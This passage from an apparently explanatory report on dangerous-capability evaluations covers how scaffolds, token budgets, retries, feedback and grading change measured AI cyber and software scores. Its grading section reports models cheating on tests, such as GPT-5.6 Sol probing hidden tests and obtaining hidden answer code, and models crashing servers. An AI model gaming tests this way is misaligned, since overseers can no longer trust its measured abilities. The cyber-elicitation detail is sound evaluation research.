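| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Opus 4.7 gained 28 points when it moved from ReAct to the planner-actor-rater scaffold. But the table leaves out 314 runs, across both sets of questions, that ended because of a software fault. Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that its own published software couldn't read. The fault affected only Claude models, and only in the two planning scaffolds. If these runs count as wrong answers, Opus 4.7 scores 70% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and the gain shrinks to 14 points. The smaller figure assumes that all the lost runs would have failed, and the larger one that they would have succeeded as often as the others,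 so the true gain is probably between the two.

The same choice affects which model looks better. Gemini is well ahead of Opus 4.7 in ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, Opus 4.7 is ahead if the lost runs are excluded and behind if they count as wrong.

No scaffold was best for every model. The three Claude models scored highest with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored highest with the planner-executor. The difference between these two scaffolds was small enough to be due to chance for Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5. It was much clearer for Haiku, which scored 26 points higher with the planner-actor-rater, and for Gemini, which scored 11 points higher with the planner-executor.

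The comparisons with ReAct are harder to interpret because ReAct had an interactive web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of the loop and the tools. This problem doesn't affect the reversal between Haiku and Gemini, because the two planning scaffolds had the same tools.

Starace had predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The gap may have narrowed on the easier questions because they leave a strong model little room to improve. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to use hard tasks, so developers shouldn't assume that better models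 will make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

To save money, Starace departed from the pre-registered plan and ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off. This may have made the gaps larger, because a scaffold that gets a model to plan might help less if the model already reasons at length before acting.

### Specialist and general scaffolds

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider range of tests in *Just a Wrapper?*, using results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent scores and costs. For most tests, the leaderboard has results from a scaffold made for that test and from one general scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python code.

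Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, though some used far more tokens to do it. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress in models. After accounting for price and differences between the tests, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model did.

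That last finding depends a lot on which scaffolds are on the leaderboard. All the comparisons use the same general scaffold as a baseline, and a weaker baseline would have made every specialist scaffold look better. Most specialist scaffolds appear on only one test, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the test. Some may be so closely fitted to their test that they would be of little use on others.

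A specialist scaffold is often the more realistic choice in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a serious attacker can build tools for the job, as the Project Naptime team did for GPT-4 Turbo. A general scaffold may be closer to what an amateur would use.

The benefit also varied between models. The specialist scaffold made all the models cheaper to run and more accurate on a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers. But on GAIA, switching to it helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping the same relative ranking.

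### When opposite effects cancel

A scaffold can make no difference on average and still decide the result for a particular model. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds, with these invented scores:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | |

Moving from Scaffold 1 to Scaffold 2 adds 20 points to Model A's score and takes 20 from Model B's, so the two scaffolds have the same average. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. If the threshold is 40%, each model passes it with one scaffold and falls short with the other. A team that looked only at the averages might pick a scaffold for convenience and misjudge one of the models.

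Nadgir and colleagues report a similar effect on CORE-Bench. Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 82% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, while GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 85% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode, but the same change added less than 3 points in Codex, so it probably explains little of the gain.

Scaffold effects can also cancel out across tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each scaffold, CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but it solved six only with CORE-Agent and another six only with OpenCode. Each task was run once, so some of the disagreement must be chance. Even so, if one of those sets of six contained the tasks closest to a dangerous use, the identical averages would hide an important difference.

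Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for ranking models. They separate the differences between models that persist in every scaffold, with variance σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup>, from those that depend on how well a model and a scaffold suit each other, with variance σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup>. Even with an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of a ranking on one benchmark cannot exceed

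$$R_{\max} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

where *n* is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking is free of error. If the two variances are equal, testing in one scaffold limits reliability to 0.5, and testing in four raises the limit to 0.8. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula, because more tasks in the same scaffold only measure the same mismatch more precisely. On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, unlimited extra tasks would have added at most about 0.10 to reliability.

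Other researchers think interactions matter less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a new scaffold changes agents' scores but roughly preserves their ranking, perhaps because few scaffolds are designed around a particular model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed results from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each scaffold and another for each model accounts for 98.9% of the variation in those results. This is weak evidence against interactions, because the formula has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 results to fit, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

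Even if rankings are stable, whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on its score. On SWE-bench, changing the scaffold typically moved a model's score by 15.6 points, while repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points.

### Scaffolds in cyber tests

Two studies from September 2026 compared scaffolds on tasks closer to dangerous capabilities, with quite different results.

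In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked them to find an input that would make the program run a specific, hard-to-reach piece of code. This is one part of finding security flaws, but far short of a full attack. With feedback on how close its inputs came to reaching that code, Qwen3.7-Max passed 30% of the tasks in Claude Code, 13% in its developer's own scaffold, 2% in Codex and none in Terminus 2, a general scaffold. A team using only Terminus 2 would have concluded that the model couldn't do these tasks.

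Differences in effort don't fully explain the gap. Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls per attempt in Terminus 2 and passed 4% of the tasks, while in its maker's scaffold it made 68 and passed 17%. It did best in Claude Code, where it passed 35%. Each model had only one try at each of 60 tasks, so small differences mean little, but a gap between 0% and 30% is far too large to be chance.

*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that had already broken into a computer could keep their access after events such as a restart. Replacing the ReAct scaffold with Codex or Claude Code raised the final success rate by only 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points. The commercial scaffolds helped more with the first stage, writing suitable files. Claude Sonnet 5 completed that stage on 79% of tasks in Claude Code and 62% in ReAct. Most of this advantage disappeared by the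 end because the agent still had to get the operating system to accept and run the files.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on how evaluators count blocked tasks. Codex's own safety rules blocked GPT-5.6 Sol in all three attempts on 22 of the 203 tasks. Chen and colleagues left these tasks out, which gives a success rate in Codex of 81 out of 181, or 44.8%, compared with 86 out of 203, or 42.4%, in ReAct. If the blocked tasks count as failures, the rate in Codex falls to 39.9%, below the rate in ReAct. The fairest comparison of capability would use only the 181 tasks that the model could attempt in both scaffolds. As with refusals by the model, an evaluator who wants to measure capability should remove the block before testing.

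### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Evaluators often run all models in the same scaffold so that the scores are comparable. But a shared scaffold may suit some models better and understate the abilities of the others. Tuning a scaffold for each model brings each score closer to what the model can do, but a difference between two models' scores may then reflect how well the engineers tuned each scaffold.

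A shared scaffold may still favor some models over others. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a company can train its model inside its own scaffold and then adjust the scaffold to the model, a process outsiders cannot easily copy. Some evidence suggests that models do better in their maker's scaffold. On ten scenarios from *AgencyBench* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher with Anthropic's agent software than in a general scaffold. But METR found no such advantage for the same model on METR's own tasks, and the Qwen and Kimi models that Shi and colleagues tested did better in a competitor's scaffold than in their makers'. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model will perform best in its maker's scaffold.

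A possible compromise is to give each model its own scaffold but spend the same number of hours tuning each one. In practice, the effort is often uneven. According to Starace, the original time-horizon study spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and less on the others.

The better approach depends on what the developer wants to know. If the question is whether a model has reached a capability threshold, under-elicitation is the more dangerous mistake, and comparability with other models matters less. To find a system's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. The evaluator should then choose the scaffold using tasks separate from the final test, as METR does with its dev set.

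Comparability matters more when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it is no more capable than an old one. OpenAI relied partly on this kind of argument when it compared gpt-oss with o3. If the old model had the better scaffold, the new one could look safer than it is.

The same problem arises when a developer tracks progress over time, because scaffolds change too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* lists three SWE-bench submissions from different dates that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold of the same name. They scored 40%, 55% and 63%. To find out how much of a gain comes from a new model, the developer has to rerun the old model in the new scaffold.

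## Token budgets, repeated attempts and feedback

Evaluators have to limit how long a scaffold's loop runs. Most set a token budget, though some limit the time, money or number of steps instead. They also decide how many times a model may try each task and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a measured success rate as the joint result of the model, the tasks, the scaffold, the budget and the rules for spending it. On this view, a score is an estimate for one configuration rather than for the model alone.

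The size of a token budget depends on which tokens are counted. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* counts only the tokens a model writes, whereas *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) also counts the tokens it reads. Because the model rereads the conversation at every step, a model that takes 100 steps in a conversation averaging 50,000 tokens reads five million tokens, even if it writes only 100,000. Two teams could therefore correctly report the same attempt as using 100,000 tokens or about five million.

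### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied how much evaluators miss by stopping early. In their main experiment, they ran three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same ReAct scaffold. They added existing AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 attempted all seven benchmarks.

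They made three simple changes to the usual set-up. They gave the model a much larger token budget. They also used context compaction, which meant that whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary so that the attempt could continue. Finally, they let the model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a separate language model ended the attempt if three answers in a row were equivalent.

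Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the other five it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended once it was. These are the average gains from going beyond the budgets that evaluators typically use, with both kinds of attempt combined:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
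|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is a little misleading, because going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is a small step. At the measured rates, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about nine points on TerminalBench but only about one on SWE-Bench Pro. The reported gain also depends on the choice of baseline. TerminalBench's leaderboard limits time, not tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the equivalent token budget. Their estimates ranged from 0.9 to 7.3 million, and they measured the gain from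 the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, starts the comparison at one million tokens and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rises by about 25%.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the typical 16,000 tokens. Perhaps more tokens can't make up for medical knowledge a model lacks. McFadyen and colleagues also suggest that the scaffold may not have suited the task, or that the LLM judge may have been unable to recognise better answers.

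A curve counted as flattened if its slope at the largest budget tested implied that a tenfold increase would add less than one point. By that standard, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept improving, although with only 12 problems, a few lucky solutions could change this result. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off before the typical budget, but most did before five million tokens.

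Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, which is a problem for a developer testing whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

Readers often can't tell how large the budget was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including system cards and leaderboards. 69% of the sources omitted the token budget, and 56% omitted the number of attempts per task.

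### Cyber challenges and cyber ranges

AISI had already found large effects in cybersecurity in a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models tended to level off sooner because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes.

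Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at a little over five points each. If the imaginary team with a two-million-token budget and a pass@1 of 30% saw the same rate of improvement, its model would cross the 40% threshold at around seven million tokens. (The pattern can't continue forever, since success rates stop at 100%.)

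An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,000 for one model. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI built two: "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This improvement required no particular skill from the person running the model. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed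 an average of 9.8 of the 32 corporate steps, and the best single run at any budget completed 22.

Later models finished the job. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times out of ten. But no model AISI tested could complete that range with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a 10-million-token limit would have reported, truthfully, that no model could carry out the whole attack. (Neither range had active defenders, and the models began with access to the network, so finishing one is easier than attacking a well-protected company.)

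In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, progress on The Last Ones levelled off within 100 million tokens for both Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mythos had little left to gain by then, while Sonnet was still near the bottom, so only Sonnet's plateau suggests that the model can't do the task.

Most of this cyber evidence comes from AISI, and McFadyen and colleagues reused the institute's data, so the studies don't independently confirm each other. *Beyond Success Rate* provides a separate check, using the public Cybench challenges and budgets in dollars. It recorded complete attempts and then worked out which ones would have succeeded under a lower limit. Raising the limit above $0.80 per attempt increased Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4%, but GPT-5.5's only from 91.5% to 94.0%, because GPT-5.5 solved most challenges cheaply. The gap between the two models was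 36 points under the low limit and about 20 under the high one. On a defensive test, in which models investigated past attacks using security logs, doubling one model's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 added less than a point.

### How fast models seem to improve

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, focusing on the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one. In February 2026 it estimated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

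All of those estimates come from attempts limited to 2.5 million tokens, which AISI knows is low. It keeps the limit so it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

AISI later compared token budgets and found that the measured rate of progress across models released over the preceding year was about 60% higher at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

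One reason is that long tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model had needed for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0:

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.7 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 1.0$$

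A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these determine whether a strong model's measured time horizon is two hours or ten. The same limit has little effect on an old model that fails at everything over an hour, so the trend in horizons looks flatter than it would if every model had a generous budget.

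The exact figures are uncertain, though. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and AISI needed a special fitting method to estimate horizons at budgets where the models solve nearly every task. The human times are also uncertain. AISI estimated in its paper on the ranges that an expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, but gave a figure of roughly 20 hours in a later post.

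Another group, Lyptus Research, found a similar effect of budget on a single model. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That increase is well over one doubling, or most of a year of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time the group estimated.

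### Running out of tokens without needing more

A bigger token budget didn't help one model in a joint exercise by testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission, even though the model had used up its budget on most of the tasks it failed. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe two open models, which they call Model E and Model F, attempting two sets of hacking challenges. The starting budget was 2.5 million tokens, with ten attempts at each challenge.

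On Cybench, the harder set, Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failures. The testers doubled the budget to five million tokens, but the success rate of around 10% barely changed. Most successes on both sets came early, and both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively. Model F, by contrast, often gave up long before the limit, but it did slightly worse on Cybench.

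One doubling is a small test compared with AISI's twentyfold range, but at the rate in AISI's illustration it would have added about five points, half of Model E's score. The most likely explanation is that these models were much weaker than the ones that keep improving, though the report doesn't identify them. But METR's test of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where four times the tokens barely changed the horizon, suggests that stronger models can level off too. So an evaluator can't tell from the number of exhausted attempts whether the budget was too small. The best check is to raise the budget on at least some tasks and see whether the model solves more of them.

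### Repeated attempts

Instead of letting one attempt run longer, an evaluator can start again. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − *p*, and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

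If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts (*p* = 5%) and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (*k* = 10) is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40.1%.

This formula applies to one task, and it gives the wrong answer if an evaluator puts in an average over tasks with different success rates. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task has a pass@10 of 40.1%. If the model instead has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, its average success rate is still 5%. Its pass@10 is 65.1% on the tasks it can solve and zero on the rest, so the average pass@10 is only 32.6%. If the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others, repeated attempts don't help, and its pass@10 stays at 5%.

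An evaluator should therefore estimate pass@k for each task and then take the average. If a model made *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded, the standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all failures. With one success in ten attempts, a random five will include the success half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting 10% into the simpler formula would give 41%. That formula gives estimates that are too low on average because the 10% is itself a noisy estimate. The method only works if *n* is at least *k*, so a team that made five attempts can't use it to estimate pass@10 without pooling them with other attempts.

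In the joint exercise, models often solved a challenge on some attempts but not others. This happened on 57% of the 79 challenges in the easier set for Model F, and on 49% for Model E. Averages hide these partial successes. According to Seah and colleagues, running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty in the average success rate. A team that wants only the average could therefore save money by stopping at five, but a team interested in rare successes would need to run more attempts.

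Pass@10 normally uses ten times as many tokens as pass@1, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from starting afresh or from using more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated the two by dividing one fixed budget among ten shorter attempts. Success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on TerminalBench. On the last three benchmarks, ten short attempts beat one long one only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because with smaller budgets each short attempt ran out of tokens before making useful progress. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split.

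HealthBench had the largest gain, from 50% to 78%, but errors by its LLM judge may account for part of it. On a sample of answers, the judge scored 17% well above the consensus of two stronger judges and 18% well below it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out. They would in a simple average, but pass@10 needs only one answer above the pass mark, so one score that is too high can turn ten failures into a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference. This was a much smaller problem on Humanity's Last Exam, where the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers. At that error rate, ten attempts would add at most about half a percentage point.

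### Who can try again

For pass@k to be a reasonable measure of what an attacker could get from a model, the attacker has to be able to repeat an attempt and recognise when it has worked. Someone trying to break into a practice copy of a company's software can do both. They can run the model all night, throw away the failures and use the one exploit that works. The value of *k* should reflect how much time and money they have.

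Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes some of the conditions that determine whether an attacker could realistically retry. Retrying is realistic when failure leaves the target unchanged and has few consequences, as may be the case for criminals who attack many poorly monitored systems. It is much less realistic for a state trying to enter one sensitive network undetected, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders and permanently close the way in. Pass@1 is the better measure for that attacker, though even it might overstate the chance of success if the practice network has no monitoring.

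If an attacker has many targets but gets only one chance at each, the relevant measure is pass@1, not pass@10. The expected number of successes is the number of targets multiplied by the average success rate. A 5% pass@1 is not a low score in this setting, because the model would break into about 50 of 1,000 similar networks.

Checking success is harder outside computing. A person with ten laboratory protocols from a model may be unable to tell which one works without trying them, and each trial could take weeks and require materials that are hard to get. Scoring the model on its best protocol would then overstate how much it helps, because the user couldn't tell which one that was. This scoring would be fairer if the user had an expert to pick out the best protocol, or if the model could identify it reliably.

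### Telling the model whether it succeeded

Correctness feedback raises the same issue within one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks, by an average of 6 to 17 points. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

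Feedback probably has a large effect on Humanity's Last Exam because a model without it settles on a wrong answer and keeps repeating it. Almost all of the attempts without feedback on that benchmark ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. Telling the model that its answer is wrong can prompt it to try another. Feedback also rewards guessing, so the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, on which any model could score 100% with four options and unlimited submissions.

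For hacking, feedback is often realistic because the target supplies it. A model that runs its own exploit can see whether it opened a command line. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic for tasks like these, where code or another external check can show whether an answer is correct, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. For example, a would-be poisoner asking about chemistry has nobody to check the answers.

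Even their no-feedback condition gave the models some help, because an attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was right, including one the model later abandoned. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. An evaluator who reports "no feedback" should therefore also report which answer counted.

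### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which could raise pass@k even if a typical attempt becomes less likely to succeed. Seah and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. Model E's average success rate fell significantly at the higher settings, while Model F's hardly changed, possibly because its other settings already excluded unlikely tokens. The researchers didn't measure the effect on pass@10, so a high temperature might still help an attacker with many tries.

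Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which determines how much they reason before they answer or act. McFadyen and colleagues used high settings throughout, so their results don't show how much the setting matters. In *Beyond Success Rate*, changing GPT-5.5 from its default effort to high raised its score on the defensive test from 81.0% to 81.4% and its cost by 14%. This result from one model on one defensive test is weak evidence about other models and tests. Reasoning also uses tokens that the model could have used for actions, so more effort might lower the score when the token budget is tight.

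### Cost per success

Evaluators have to cap the budget somewhere, and a cap based on what they can afford is hard to defend when a government could afford more. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If an average attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*.

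In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. Many criminals can afford that, even though a 1.7% success rate looks harmless. Evaluators can compare the cost per success with the resources of the attacker in their threat scenario, which is easier than deciding whether a 1.7% success rate is high.

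The cost per success still depends on when the evaluator stops each attempt. In a second challenge, moving through a network, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The successful attempts cost only $7.15 on average. Most of the money went on failures that ran to the 1,000-step limit, so an attacker who gave up sooner could probably have paid far less than $965 per success.

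AISI and Irregular therefore recommend calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

That point is a good guide to what a thrifty attacker would spend, but it can be well below the budget at which the model shows the most capability. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Its cost per success rose from $1.03 to $1.45, and by the same accounting the additional successes cost about $4.60 each. A developer testing whether the model can do the task at all should keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks,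 or until the cost exceeds what the attacker in the scenario could pay.

Dollar costs also go out of date. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so it suggests also reporting token counts or repeating the tests regularly. When a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success to calculate, so Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping. Failure after spending $10,000 is much better evidence of inability than failure after spending $2. Even after a hundred failed attempts at $1 each, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is nearly 3%, so the expected cost of a success could be as low as $34.

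## Grading: deciding what counts as success

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model had repeatedly broken the rules of the test, and the time horizon depended on how METR graded those attempts.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
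| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR calls an attempt cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task it used its trial submissions to learn about hidden tests, and on another it obtained hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

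METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11.3-hour estimate. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. But METR endorsed none of the three figures, because the estimate depended heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them. A horizon of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of that interval equals more than five years of full-time work.

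To judge the risk, METR used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model below even the High threshold in that category, but at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

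METR's conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than a working measurement would have been. A long-term trend can't reveal a model that has departed from the trend, and the benchmark scores came from the company that made the model. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it made no changes to its conclusions because of that review.)

### What a rule-breaking attempt shows

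Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It solves the task as intended twice, fails three times, and passes five times by exploiting a flaw in the test. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the exploits as failures, 40% if the evaluator discards them (two of the remaining five attempts), and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes.

One reason to count exploits as failures is that they may show no skill at the task. A model that copies the answer to a programming problem hasn't shown that it can program. But it might have solved the problem without copying if the flaw had not been there, so the 20% is a lower bound on how often the model would have succeeded without the exploit. For a developer worried about missing a dangerous ability, this possible undercount is a form of under-elicitation.

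Discarding the five attempts that used exploits avoids treating them as evidence of inability, but it assumes the model would otherwise have done as well on them as on the rest. This is doubtful if models tend to look for exploits when they are stuck. The remaining attempts would then be the ones that were going well, and 40% would be too high. Discarding also removes the most data from the tasks where models use exploits most often, as METR found with its long tasks.

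Counting exploits as successes makes most sense when the evaluator cares about the outcome and a real attacker could use the same method. If a model reaches a file on a practice network by a route the designers overlooked, that route would serve a criminal just as well as the intended one. A leaked answer key would be useless to a criminal because it exists only in the test. Some cases fall in between, such as breaking into the software that grades the test. This might take real hacking skill, which is relevant to a cyber threshold, even though it is poor evidence that the model can do the assigned task.

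In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the center's old test logs and found examples of both kinds. In 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a model succeeded because it had found the answer or a walkthrough online, which shows no hacking ability. On an internal benchmark about exploiting known security flaws, models got credit in 4.8% of logs for crashing the server with a flood of traffic or a similar attack instead of using the intended flaw. This might count as a success if the threat is sabotage, but not if it is data theft.

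Both percentages are lower bounds, and a small share of all logs can be a large share of the successes. If a model passed 10% of its attempts and 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, its score without the cheating would be 5.2%.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. METR thinks the scaffold's prompt and the wording of a task can affect them. On AISI's cyber tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4 (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, at 7.8%. A developer therefore can't use the cheating rate from one set of tasks to correct the score on another.

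### Automatic checks

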